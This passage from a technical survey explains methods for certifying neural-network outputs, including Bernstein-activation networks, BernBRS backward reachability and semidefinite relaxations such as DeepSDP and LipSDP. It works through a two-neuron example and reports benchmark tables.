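| MNIST, 0.1 | 86% | 85% | 95% | 95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 57% | 54% | 82% | 88% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39% | 37% | 49% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31% | 30% | 37% | 38% |

The Bernstein network did better than the ReLU network in 13 of the 24 comparisons, equally well in 3 and worse in 8. All eight losses were on convolutional networks, the more accurate ones, so the best ReLU network matched or beat the best Bernstein network in every setting. Khedr and Shoukry claimed state-of-the-art verified accuracy in the preprint, but in the 2024 conference version they say that they don't claim the best results on these datasets and that such results usually require longer training and carefully tuned schedules.

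Computing the intervals adds between 0.2 and 5 times the ordinary training time, depending on the polynomial degree and network size. Training time per epoch also grows roughly linearly with the degree on the two larger of three architectures.

Khedr and Shoukry also trained ReLU and Bernstein controllers for a simulated quadrotor, using the same data and architectures. The reachable sets that Bern-IBP computed for the Bernstein controllers were much closer in volume to sampled estimates of the true sets than those that CROWN and α-CROWN computed for the ReLU controllers. Some of this advantage may come from differences between the functions the controllers learned.

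### Enclosing an activation between parallel lines

In BernBRS, Albool and Shoukry recover some of the lost dependence by propagating linear bounds through Bernstein networks. They enclose each activation between two parallel lines with the same slope s as the chord between the activation's end values. The lines' offsets are the smallest and largest Bernstein coefficients of σ(z) − sz, as in BERN-NN's linearisation.

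For the activation (z + 2)²/8 on [−2, 2], the slope is ½ and the coefficients of σ(z) − z/2 are 0 + 1, 0 − 0 and 2 − 1. Hence z/2 ≤ σ(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Albool and Shoukry also compute these coefficients on each half of the interval. Here they are 1, ½, ½ on the left and ½, ½, 1 on the right, which raises the lower line to z/2 + ½. Adding the two neurons then gives

x₁ + 1 ≤ f(x) ≤ x₁ + 2.

The output bound is [0, 3], compared with [0, 4] from Bern-IBP and a true range of [0.25, 2.5].

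Because each neuron's lines are parallel, the network's upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant. Each neuron's contribution to this looseness is exactly the gap between its lines times the size of its coefficient in the backward pass, and the constant is the sum of these contributions. In the example it is ½ + ½ = 1.

Albool and Shoukry prove that the gap between the lines is at most proportional to the square of the interval's width, so halving a neuron's interval cuts its gap to about a quarter. In the example, the gap falls from ½ to ⅛. The parallelogram around a ReLU's kink shrinks only in proportion to the width, but it disappears after one split at zero.

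### Splitting by activation pattern

BernBRS uses these bounds for backward reachability. Given a target set of outputs, it returns an inner set that contains only allowed inputs that lead to the target and an outer set that contains all such inputs. If the target is the unsafe region and the outer set is empty, the network is safe.

Suppose the target in the example is an output of at most 2. The upper bound x₁ + 2 proves this for every input with x₁ ≤ 0, so the inner set is half of the square. The lower bound x₁ + 1 rules out no inputs, so the outer set is the whole square. The true set covers about 88% of the square.

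To close this gap, BernBRS splits the problem into activation patterns, each consisting of a box of inputs and an interval for each neuron's pre-activation. For each pattern, the method computes linear bounds, then works backwards from the target to shrink the intervals. If the pattern remains undecided, the method splits the input or the neurons, choosing the split that it estimates will reduce the gap most.

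Halving a neuron's interval is often inefficient when there are many inputs. With 1,024 inputs drawn uniformly from a box and typical random weights, almost every pre-activation falls in the central 9% of its possible range. BernBRS therefore restricts a neuron to this central part and treats the two tails as separate patterns. Splitting p neurons at once this way creates at most 2p + 1 patterns, compared with 3^p if every combination of the three parts were a separate pattern.

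This split works well for classifying most of the input volume. A safety proof must also cover the tails, where an adversarial input may well lie because an attacker chooses extreme pixel values.

Albool and Shoukry tested image classifiers of degree 9 with up to 2.3 million parameters. They chose each target so that about half of the input box was in the true set. The inner ratio in the table is the inner set's volume divided by the true set's volume, averaged over three images. One group of networks had limits on its weights and slopes, and the other was trained against interval bounds.

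| Classifier | Box half-width | Inner ratio, limited slopes | Inner ratio, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 layers of 100 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 500 | 8/255 | 0.48 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 layers of 500 | 8/255 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Interval training probably did worse because it used much smaller boxes than the test. For the networks with layers of 500, the training radius was at most 0.001, while the test used 8/255, or about 0.031.

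A baseline that combined CROWN's linear bounds with input splitting found no inner set in any of the 108 runs, and its outer set was the whole box in 105 of them. It typically made 4,095 splits, enough to halve each piece only about twelve times, while the images have at least 784 inputs. Albool and Shoukry did not compare BernBRS with the backward methods that split ReLU neurons, because those methods don't support Bernstein activations. The test therefore shows that splitting neurons helps, but not that Bernstein networks are easier to analyse than ReLU networks.

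These classifiers also depart from the original training method by fixing every neuron's interval at [−5, 5] and adding a penalty when training examples produce values outside it. Other inputs could still produce such values, so a verifier has to compute new coefficients whenever its bounds extend beyond that interval.

### Proofs about a surrogate

Bernstein networks can also model other kinds of systems. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) uses two of them to search control software for faults that cause physical harm. The first predicts the machine's next state, and the second scores how well a sequence of states satisfies the safety specification. A program with k possible paths per control cycle has k^H paths over H cycles, or 59,049 for three paths and ten cycles. RampoNN therefore groups the paths and uses the two networks to bound the score for each group. If the lowest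 possible score is safe, the method discards the group. Otherwise it searches the group for a real violation.

In tests on a water tank and an engine controller, this method found faults up to 98.27% faster. If that figure is a reduction in running time, the method was up to about 58 times as fast. Discarding a group is sound only if the first network's prediction error is within a known limit, which Tsujio and colleagues assume is given. A violation found in the original system is valid without this assumption.

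Albool and Shoukry study two further surrogates. For the first, they linearise the motion of Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, around a recorded run. The controller is a Bernstein network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and BernBRS analyses it directly. Composing the controller with 20 steps of the linearised motion gives a 40-layer network. Extra neurons copy the state forward without error, because a Bernstein polynomial with evenly spaced coefficients reproduces its input z exactly.

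The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs. For five of these falls, BernBRS computed which states up to 20 steps earlier lead to a fall in the linearised model. The 200 computations took 12.4 GPU hours. All of them passed a check against sampled states of the linearised model, but some values in that model reached a million, far beyond anything the robot could do. A proof about such states is weak evidence about the simulator, and even weaker evidence about a physical robot.

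The second surrogate replaces the last block and classifier of TinyBERT, a small language model that labels sentences as positive or negative. It agrees with TinyBERT on 99.2% of the test sentences. In 43 sentences, Albool and Shoukry allowed one word to vary within a box around its internal representation. The boxes contained 6,321 vocabulary words, and BernBRS proved that 6,320 of them leave the surrogate's label unchanged. TinyBERT's own label didn't change for any of the 6,321, even when "ruthless" replaced "brutal" in a positive review, so the test cannot show whether BernBRS would distinguish substitutions that change TinyBERT's label from those that don't.

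Albool and Shoukry state that their guarantees cover only the surrogates, and that the link to the simulator and to TinyBERT is empirical. If the surrogate's output could be proven to differ from the original's by at most δ on the whole input set, widening the surrogate's bound by δ would make it sound for the original. Fatnassi and Yamamoto do this neuron by neuron in BERN-NN, where the distance between a ReLU and its polynomial is known. For a surrogate trained to imitate a transformer, proving such a δ requires bounding the transformer itself, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

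### Should the network be built for the verifier?

A proof about a newly trained replacement does not apply to the ReLU network a company already uses. The company could deploy the replacement instead, but it would then have to repeat all its other tests and accept any loss of accuracy.

Khedr and Shoukry call their approach "Design-for-Certifiability" and argue that it shifts work from verification to training. The approach makes sense for a small, untrained controller because an engineer can deploy the Bernstein network itself, as in the Half-Cheetah study, without needing a surrogate. It is less practical for a large pretrained model, which would take a lot of compute to retrain.

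Changing the activation also means giving up existing tools. Branch and bound for ReLU networks did not carry over directly to another polynomial architecture, so Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022) had to develop a new bounding method in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*. Bernstein networks may attract users for other reasons, since *From Dead Neurons to Deep Approximators* (2026) proposes them as an alternative to residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output.

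But an engineer who is free to choose the network can also train a ReLU network to be easy to certify. On the image benchmarks, the best of these ReLU networks were at least as good as the best Bernstein networks, and they work with the standard verifiers. The case for Bernstein activations is therefore stronger for small controllers, where the quadrotor results favour them, than for image classifiers.

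## The semidefinite relaxation of a network

One quadratic equation and two linear inequalities describe the graph of the ReLU exactly. Semidefinite programming can use these conditions directly, so it works on ordinary ReLU networks without the polynomial approximation that Bernstein methods need.

### ReLU as a quadratic equation

A number y equals max(0, z) exactly when

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y² = yz.

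The equation is equivalent to y(y − z) = 0, so y is either 0 or z, and the inequalities make y the larger of the two. A quadratic inequality also describes an input range, since xⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ] exactly when (xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ) ≥ 0.

Bounding a network's output now means maximising a linear function of its neurons under linear and quadratic constraints. This reformulation is exact, so the problem is still NP-hard. It is hard because products such as yz and y² make the set of solutions non-convex.

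### Lifting

In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) treat every product as a new variable. This step is called lifting because it moves the problem into a space with many more dimensions. It works as follows for a network with one hidden layer.

1. Stack the number 1, the inputs and the neurons into a vector v = (1, x, y), and let P = vvᵀ. The entries of P are the products of all pairs of entries of v.
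2. Rewrite each constraint in terms of P. If z = x₁ + x₂, then y² = yz says that the y² entry equals the sum of the x₁y and x₂y entries. This is a linear equation.
3. Describe which matrices have the form vvᵀ. They are the symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalue, rank one and a 1 in the top left corner.
4. Drop the rank condition, which is the only non-convex one, and maximise the output over the matrices that remain.

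Every actual state of the network gives a matrix that meets the remaining conditions, so the maximum is a sound upper bound. It may exceed the true maximum because matrices of higher rank can also meet these conditions.

Each of these extra matrices, like any symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue and a 1 in the corner, contains the average products of pairs of entries of some random vector (1, x, y). The relaxed program therefore chooses a random state instead of a single one, and each constraint must hold only on average. Two rules still limit the program. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the square, and (E(ab))² ≤ E(a²)·E(b²), where E denotes the average.

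### The bound on the two-neuron example

Raghunathan and colleagues use the two-neuron network to compare their relaxation with the triangle program. They plot the two feasible sets but do not compute the bound, although the calculation takes only a few lines.

Call the neurons y₁ and y₂, their sum s and their difference d. The output of the network is s. The two ReLU equations are y₁² = y₁(x₁ + x₂) and y₂² = y₂(x₁ − x₂). Adding them and doubling gives

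s² + d² = 2x₁s + 2x₂d,

and completing the squares turns this into

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂².

The right side is at most 2 on the input square, so s − x₁ is at most √2. Since x₁ ≤ 1, the output is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.414. The triangle program gives a bound of 3, and the true maximum is 2.

The same argument works in the relaxed program, where the equation holds on average. The average of (s − x₁)² is at most 2, so the average of s − x₁ is at most √2, and the average of x₁ is at most 1.

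The relaxation can't give a tighter bound than this, because the following matrix meets all of its constraints and gives an output of 1.207 + 1.207 = 2.414.

| | 1 | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| x₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.207 | 1.207 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| y₁ | 1.207 | 1.207 | 0.5 | 1.707 | 1.207 |
| y₂ | 1.207 | 1.207 | −0.5 | 1.207 | 1.707 |

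For example, the y₁² entry is 1.707, which equals the x₁y₁ entry plus the x₂y₁ entry, as the ReLU equation requires.

This matrix is the average of vvᵀ over two states. The first has input (1, 1) and neuron values 1.707 and 0.707, and the second has input (1, −1) and neuron values 0.707 and 1.707. The network cannot produce either state. At (1, 1), for example, its neuron values are 2 and 0. For the first neuron, y² − yz is −0.5 in the first state and +0.5 in the second, so the equation y² = yz fails in both states but holds on average.

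The lower end of the output interval is exact because the program requires each neuron's average to be at least 0. The full interval is [0, 2.414], compared with [0, 3] for α-CROWN and [0, 2.5] for BERN-NN at degree 2 after clipping.

### One neuron alone and many together

For a single ReLU, the equation y² = yz can be written as E(y − z/2)² = E(z²)/4, where the left side is the average of the square. Hence

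E(y) ≤ (E(z) + √E(z²))/2.

The bound loosens as the average of z² grows. Suppose z lies in [−6, 10] and averages 0. The range constraint then allows z² to average up to 60, so y can average up to √60/2 ≈ 3.87, while the triangle allows only 3.75. Raghunathan and colleagues likewise find that the triangle is tighter for one neuron in isolation. On an interval centred at zero, such as [−2, 2], the two upper bounds are identical.

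When several neurons share inputs, the semidefinite program has an advantage over the triangle program because it limits the neurons jointly, which the triangle program does not. At the average input (1, 0), each neuron in the example could reach 1.5 on its own if its z² averaged 4. But z₁² + z₂² = 2x₁² + 2x₂², which is at most 4, so the averages of z₁² and z₂² can add up to at most 4. If each average is 2, neither neuron can exceed (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207.

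The semidefinite bound's advantage over the triangle bound grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues consider a network with d inputs in [−1, 1], m hidden neurons, random weights of ±1, and an output that sums all the neurons. The triangle bound is at least md/2, because the triangle relaxation allows each neuron to output d/2 at the input 0. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. If m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound grows like √d, and the semidefinite bound is within a constant factor of the true maximum, because a random corner of the input box produces an output of about 0.4·m√d.

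The proof uses a simpler bound, √d · ‖W‖ · ‖c‖, where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of the first weight matrix and c contains the output weights. In the two-neuron example, all three factors are √2, so the bound is 2.83, which is already below the triangle bound.

### Deeper networks and the MNIST test

With several hidden layers, P has a row for every neuron in the network, and each layer's neurons act as inputs to the next. Unlike in BERN-NN, the degree stays at 2 however many layers there are, but P grows with the whole network. For an MNIST network with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, P has 1,135 rows and about 645,000 distinct entries.

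The program also needs a range constraint on every hidden neuron, with limits l and u from interval arithmetic. These constraints keep the average squares small. When Raghunathan and colleagues left them out, they could not certify more than 90% of the test images.

They tested three fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, with ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. One had been trained with a penalty on its gradient, one against the triangle relaxation and one on adversarial examples. The table gives the share of images that each method failed to certify. The attack column gives the lowest share that any sound method could reach.

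| Training | Hidden neurons | Attack | Semidefinite | Triangle program | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 500 | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Against the triangle relaxation | 500 | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| On adversarial examples | 350 | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The triangle program and the gradient bound work well only on networks trained for them. The semidefinite program was tighter than both on all three networks, although none had been trained for it. Both relaxations used interval arithmetic to limit the values of the hidden neurons. Tighter limits would help the triangle program, so the 100% figure understates what it can do, and they might help the semidefinite program too.

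The images that remained undecided were often close to being misclassified. After an attack, the correct class led by an average of 1.2 on uncertified images and 4.5 on certified ones, so the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of the uncertified images.

The semidefinite program took an average of about 25 minutes per image on a four-core CPU, compared with 5 minutes for the triangle program. At that rate, 1,000 images take more than 17 days. Much of the later work on the method has therefore focused on solvers that need less computation.

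### Proving a bound with multipliers

Lifting searches for the worst relaxed state, whereas DeepSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, searches for a proof that no state exceeds a given limit. It combines quadratic expressions that can't be negative for any allowed input, using weights called multipliers.

Each expression has a matrix. For a box with limits l and u, the matrix is

P = [ −2Γ, Γ(l + u) ; (l + u)ᵀΓ, −2lᵀΓu ],

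where the semicolon separates the rows of blocks and Γ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers γⱼ ≥ 0. Multiplying P by the vector (x, 1) on both sides gives 2Σγⱼ(xⱼ − lⱼ)(uⱼ − xⱼ), which is non-negative on the box. An ellipsoid ‖Ax + b‖₂ ≤ 1 needs only one multiplier μ ≥ 0:

P = μ · [ −AᵀA, −Aᵀb ; −bᵀA, 1 − bᵀb ].

This gives μ(1 − ‖Ax + b‖²). For a polytope Hx ≤ h, the relaxation uses products of pairs of the inequalities Hx − h ≤ 0, because the product of two non-positive numbers is non-negative.

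Fazlyab and colleagues describe the activations by four kinds of constraint, for a function φ with y = φ(z):

- **Sector.** If the graph lies between the lines αz and βz, then (y − αz)(y − βz) ≤ 0. ReLU lies on the edge of the sector [0, 1], so for ReLU this is the equation y² = yz.
- **Slope.** If every chord of the graph has a slope between α and β, then (Δy − αΔz)(Δy − βΔz) ≤ 0, where Δz and Δy are the differences between any two points on the graph.
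- **Repeated activation.** If neurons i and j use the same φ, the points (zᵢ, yᵢ) and (zⱼ, yⱼ) lie on the same graph. The slope constraint therefore applies to yᵢ − yⱼ and zᵢ − zⱼ, even if the neurons are in different layers.
- **Bounded output.** If y lies in [p, q], then (y − p)(q − y) ≥ 0.

The first three kinds also apply to activations other than ReLU. Tanh lies in the sector [0, 1] everywhere and in the narrower sector [0.48, 1] when z is between −2 and 2. Fazlyab and colleagues list [0, 1] as bounds on the sigmoid's slope, but its steepest slope is ¼, so the much tighter bounds [0, ¼] are also valid.

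For ReLU, all the constraints except the bounded-output one fit into a single matrix acting on (z, y, 1), as in *Reach-SDP* by Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020):

Q = [ 0, T, −ν ; T, −2T, ν + η ; −νᵀ, (ν + η)ᵀ, 0 ].

The vectors ν ≥ 0 and η ≥ 0 hold the multipliers for y ≥ z and y ≥ 0. The matrix T is the sum of a diagonal matrix of multipliers λᵢ for the ReLU equations and a term λᵢⱼ(eᵢ − eⱼ)(eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀ for each pair of neurons, where eᵢ is the i-th unit vector. The λᵢ may have either sign because they multiply equations, but the λᵢⱼ must be non-negative.

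If interval arithmetic shows that a neuron is always active, y = z holds as an equation, so its multiplier may have either sign too. Fazlyab and colleagues' printed formula for this refined case omits the λᵢ from the middle block of Q, although their general formula includes them. An implementation of the refined case needs to restore them.

### The S-procedure

To prove that cᵀf(x) ≤ t for every allowed input, DeepSDP writes the input, activation and output expressions in terms of the same vector (x, y, 1). It then looks for multipliers that satisfy the matrix inequality

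M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

which means that the sum has no positive eigenvalue. Here M_out represents 2(cᵀf(x) − t). For any allowed input and the neurons it produces, the M_in and M_mid expressions are non-negative. The total is never positive, so the M_out expression can't be positive either, and cᵀf(x) is at most t. Control theorists call this argument the S-procedure. All the unknown multipliers and the limit t appear linearly, so a semidefinite program can find the smallest t that the argument proves.

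In the two-neuron example, the proof of the bound 1 + √2 is the identity

1 + √2 − s = γ₁(1 − x₁²) + γ₂(1 − x₂²) + λ(y₁z₁ − y₁² + y₂z₂ − y₂²) + R,

with γ₁ = (2 + √2)/4, γ₂ = √2/4 and λ = 1/√2. The remainder is a sum of squares:

R = γ₂(s − x₁ − √2)² + γ₂(d − x₂)² + ½(1 − x₁)².

Expanding both sides confirms the identity. On the input square, the γ terms and R are non-negative and the λ term is zero, so s can't exceed 1 + √2. Anyone can check this proof without relying on the solver that found the multipliers.

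The multiplier λ also links this method to the Bernstein bounds. For any λ > 0,

y = y + λ(yz − y²) ≤ (1 + λz)²/(4λ),

because the right side is the largest value of the middle expression over all y. With λ = 1/√2, this is (z + √2)²/(4√2), the upper curve that gave a tighter bound than BERN-NN's degree-2 polynomial. In this example, the semidefinite program therefore chooses a quadratic upper curve for each neuron to suit the final bound, whereas BERN-NN fixes the curve from the neuron's interval alone.

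With the same constraints, DeepSDP and the lifted program are dual to each other and normally give the same bound. The repeated-activation constraint would not lower the bound here because the matrix above already satisfies it. The constraint requires d² to be at most 2x₂d on average, and in that matrix d² averages 1 and 2x₂d averages 2.

The S-procedure can also fail to prove a true bound. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) notes that weighted sums describe the intersection of two such constraints tightly, but generally not the intersection of three or more. The example has two box constraints and two ReLU equations, and no choice of multipliers for them proves a bound below 2.414.

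The bound also depends on the shape of the input set. If the inputs lie in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 instead of the square, then (s − x₁)² ≤ 1 and the bound is 2. This is exact, because the network returns 2 at (1, 0). The triangles give a bound of 2.414 on the same disc.

### Polytopes and ellipsoids

Each program bounds the output in one direction c. To enclose the reachable set in a polytope, DeepSDP fixes a direction for each facet and solves one program per direction. A box needs two programs per output coordinate. A robustness proof for k classes needs k − 1 programs, each bounding the margin of the correct class over one other class.

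The directions have to be chosen in advance. Hu and colleagues note that a polytope with well-chosen facets can be very tight, but that good facets are hard to find in high dimensions, where they recommend ellipsoids instead.

An ellipsoid ‖Ay + b‖₂ ≤ 1 in the output space needs only one program, in which A and b are unknown. Its volume is proportional to det(A⁻¹), so the program minimises log det(A⁻¹), which is a convex function of A. The constraint ‖Ay + b‖² ≤ 1 contains the products A² and Ab, which would make the matrix inequality non-convex. A standard rearrangement, the Schur complement, removes them. If G is the matrix that maps (x, y, 1) to Af(x) + b, and N collects the other terms, then

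N + GᵀG ⪯ 0 holds exactly when [ N, Gᵀ ; G, −I ] ⪯ 0.

G is linear in A and b, so the larger inequality is too.

But an ellipsoid can be much looser than a polytope. In the two-neuron example, an output ellipsoid is an interval with centre c and half-width r. Consider the relaxed state in which x₁ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, x₂ is 0, and both neurons equal x₁. It satisfies the input constraints and all the ReLU constraints on average, even though the neurons are sometimes negative. The output s averages 0 and s² averages 4, so (s − c)² averages 4 + c². For any interval the program can prove, this average must be at most r². So r is at least 2, and the interval is at least 4 wide.

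This is no better than interval arithmetic, while two facet programs with the same constraints give [0, 2.414]. A bounded-output constraint such as y(2 − y) ≥ 0 rules out this state, so the range constraints on neurons matter even in a network with one hidden layer.

### DeepSDP in experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues ran DeepSDP on a personal computer with 8 GB of memory. Their main comparison used random ReLU networks with ten inputs and one output. Each input could vary by 0.2 around 1, and the task was to find an upper bound on the output. The table gives the average bound over 100 networks for each depth, with the average running time in seconds in brackets.

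| Hidden layers | Linear program | Lifted relaxation | DeepSDP | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.13 (0.55) | 1.12 (0.82) | 1.07 (0.04) |
| 2 | 7.62 | 2.74 (4.71) | 2.52 (8.26) | 2.04 (25.96) |
| 3 | 50.60 | 12.21 (31.20) | 11.08 (34.18) | – |
| 4 | 368.65 | 54.15 (94.74) | 47.74 (78.95) | – |
| 5 | 3,004.9 | 266.3 (207.77) | 218.8 (164.63) | – |

The exact values come from a mixed-integer program. Fazlyab and colleagues don't give running times for the linear program but call them negligible.

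DeepSDP's upper bound is 1.05 times the exact maximum with one hidden layer and 1.24 times with two. The linear program's bound is 1.69 times the exact maximum with one layer and 3.7 times with two. Adding a constant to a network's output would change these ratios, but that is less of a concern here because the random weights and biases average zero, so the output at the centre of the input box should also average about zero.

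DeepSDP's bound grows more than fourfold with each added layer. No exact value is available for the deeper networks, so the table doesn't show how much of this growth is looseness. With five layers, the linear program's bound is nearly 14 times DeepSDP's, but DeepSDP's bound could still be far from the exact value.

The exact method is also faster than DeepSDP on the smallest networks, which have one hidden layer. It takes 0.04 seconds, about a twentieth of DeepSDP's time. Semidefinite programming becomes attractive once exact search slows down, which happened at two layers in this test.

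DeepSDP's lead over the lifted relaxation grows with depth, from 1% to 18%. The repeated-activation constraints probably explain much of this, since Raghunathan and colleagues' program has no equivalent. In a separate test on networks with ten neurons per layer, Fazlyab and colleagues found that these constraints tightened a six-sided output polytope, especially in deep networks. The benefit came from coupling neurons in different layers, since coupling neurons within the same layer made no difference, as in the two-neuron example.

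Using every pair of neurons takes a lot of computation. The largest deep networks in the tests had four layers of 100 neurons, which makes 79,800 pairs. Most of the pairs were redundant, but Fazlyab and colleagues could not tell in advance which ones would help. They left the pairs out when they plotted bounds for single-layer networks of up to 1,000 neurons.

Hu and colleagues apply the same constraints repeatedly to bound the states of a machine controlled by a network.

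### Why the same multipliers fail in LipSDP

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₂ ≤ L‖x − x′‖₂ for all pairs of inputs. It also gives an outer bound, because moving the input by at most r changes the output by at most Lr. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bound L with a semidefinite program called LipSDP. For one hidden layer with first weight matrix W₀ and second weight matrix W₁, and slopes in [0, 1], it minimises ρ subject to

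[ −ρI, W₀ᵀT ; TW₀, −2T + W₁ᵀW₁ ] ⪯ 0,

and √ρ is the bound on L. On the two-neuron example, a diagonal T gives L = 2, which is exact. The corners of the input square are √2 from the origin, where the output is 0, so the output is at most 2√2, or 2.83. This is looser than DeepSDP's 2.414, but the same L applies to every input set.

The most detailed version of LipSDP used the same matrix T as DeepSDP, including the terms that couple pairs of neurons. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) showed that this version is unsound.

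DeepSDP compares two neurons at the same input. The points (zᵢ, yᵢ) and (zⱼ, yⱼ) lie on the graph of φ, so the chord between them has an allowed slope. LipSDP compares each neuron at two inputs, which also gives a chord with an allowed slope. But its coupling terms subtract one neuron's change from another's, and the difference between two chords need not have an allowed slope.

Pauli and colleagues give an example with two ReLU neurons. When the input changes, one neuron's pre-activation rises from −1.5 to 0, so its output stays at 0. The other's pre-activation rises from 0 to 1, so its output rises by 1.

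| | Change in z | Change in y |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.5 | −1 |

The slope in the last row is −2, outside [0, 1]. The coupling expression should be non-negative, but here it is 2 · 0.5 · (−1) − 2 · (−1)² = −3. Pauli and colleagues print −2, but only the sign matters. The same numbers cause no problem for DeepSDP, because the slope between the two neurons is within [0, 1] both before and after the change. Before, the neurons are at (−1.5, 0) and (0, 0), with a slope of 0. Afterwards, they are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a slope of 1.

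The error can produce absurd bounds. Pauli and colleagues built a tanh network with two hidden neurons,

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5,

which stays within 0.085 of cos(x) for x between −π/2 and π/2. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore about 1. In this network W₀ = (−1, −1)ᵀ and W₁ = (−1, 1). If T consists only of the coupling term, then TW₀ = 0 and W₁ᵀW₁ = T, so the matrix in the inequality becomes

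[ −ρ, 0 ; 0, −T ].

It has no positive eigenvalue for any ρ > 0. The program's result would then imply that the network is constant, although the network's output falls from about 1.02 at x = 0 to about −0.03 at x = π/2.

Restricting T to diagonal matrices with non-negative entries repairs the method, because each neuron is then compared only with itself. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) states the constraint in this form. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) refers to the original lemma for the set of allowed T, so readers who implement LipSDP from that lemma need to add the restriction.

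Pauli and colleagues also used the diagonal version during training. On MNIST, with a hidden layer of 50 neurons, it reduced the Lipschitz bound from 96.6 to 8.74, while accuracy fell only from 96.65% to 96.45%. Training took 2,566 seconds instead of 56.

The correction also affects the evidence that LipSDP is tight. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues reported that the fully coupled version gave bounds nearly equal to a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. Because that version is unsound, its values may be close to the lower bound only because they are too small. The result therefore does not show that the sound, diagonal version is equally tight.

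## Where the semidefinite bound is loose and how it is tightened

The semidefinite program gives an upper bound of 2.414 for the two-neuron example, where the true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the relaxation drops one condition, that the solution matrix has rank one.

### Rank and variance

In a rank-one solution, the average of each variable's square equals the square of its average, so each variable has a single value. The solution matrix for the two-neuron example has rank two. It mixes two states, one with x₂ = 1 and the other with x₂ = −1, so x₂ averages 0 but x₂² averages 1.

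This variance raises the bound. The semidefinite limit on a neuron's average output exceeds the average of its pre-activation z by (√E(z²) − E(z))/2, which is zero when z is positive and has no variance. In the example, this gap is about 0.207 for each of the two neurons, which accounts for the whole excess of 0.414.

A bound can be exact even when the solution has rank higher than one. The program's lower bound of 0 on the same network is exact, but many inputs give the output 0, and any mixture of the corresponding solutions is also optimal. Interior-point solvers, the standard kind, converge to a solution with the highest rank among the optimal solutions. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) therefore calls the relaxation tight only if its only solution has rank one.

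### Exactness for one layer

Zhang's theorems concern a modified attack problem, which is to find the input closest to a given input x₀ that brings the last hidden layer within distance ρ of target values t. The usual problem, finding the smallest change that flips a classifier's decision, is the limit in which ρ and the target go to infinity. Zhang notes that the relaxation of the usual problem is often loose in practice.

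For a single neuron max(0, x), the relaxation of the modified problem is tight exactly when

ρ ≥ |t| or ρ < t/(1 − min(0, x₀/t)).

For x₀ = −1 and t = 1, the semidefinite bound is loose when ρ is between ½ and 1. The neuron has to output at least 1 − ρ, so the true distance is 2 − ρ until ρ reaches 1, where it drops to 0 because x₀ itself meets the output requirement. The relaxed distance can't jump, and from ρ = ½ onwards it is √(3(1 − ρ²)), which falls continuously to 0 at ρ = 1.

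The proof represents each quantity as a vector whose component along a fixed axis is the quantity's average and whose squared length is the average of its square. The solution has rank one when all the vectors lie along the axis. For a given input vector, the ReLU constraints confine the output vector to a spherical cap cut from the ball whose diameter is the input vector. The input vectors whose caps come within ρ of the target form a region bounded by a hyperboloid, and the relaxed optimum is the point of this region closest to x₀. If that point is the hyperboloid's vertex, it lies on the axis and the bound is exact. If x₀ is too far below the vertex, the closest point lies off the axis and the solution has nonzero variance.

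For a layer with weight matrix W, let t_min be the smallest target value and κ = ‖W‖² · ‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight if ρ < t_min/(2(1 + κ)) and every entry of Wx₀ − t has absolute value less than t_min²/(2ρκ). In the two-neuron example, κ = 1, so the relaxation is tight for x₀ = (0, 0), t = (1, 1) and ρ = 0.2. However, the bound on the output range of the same layer is loose.

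These conditions cover only easy cases. Since ρ is smaller than every target value, every neuron must be active, so the layer is linear wherever it meets the target and the exact problem is convex. The conditions also require WWᵀ to be invertible, which rules out layers with more neurons than inputs. The relaxation is trivially tight when x₀ already meets the target. *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks* (2025) proves that DeepSDP is also tight under certain conditions, even without the constraints that couple neurons.

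### Why a second layer breaks it

Applying a second ReLU to the output of the first changes nothing, because max(0, max(0, x)) = max(0, x). Zhang shows that it does change the relaxation. For x₀ = −1 and t = 1 the distances are:

| ρ | True distance | Relaxed, one ReLU | Relaxed, two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.43 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.39 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.21 |

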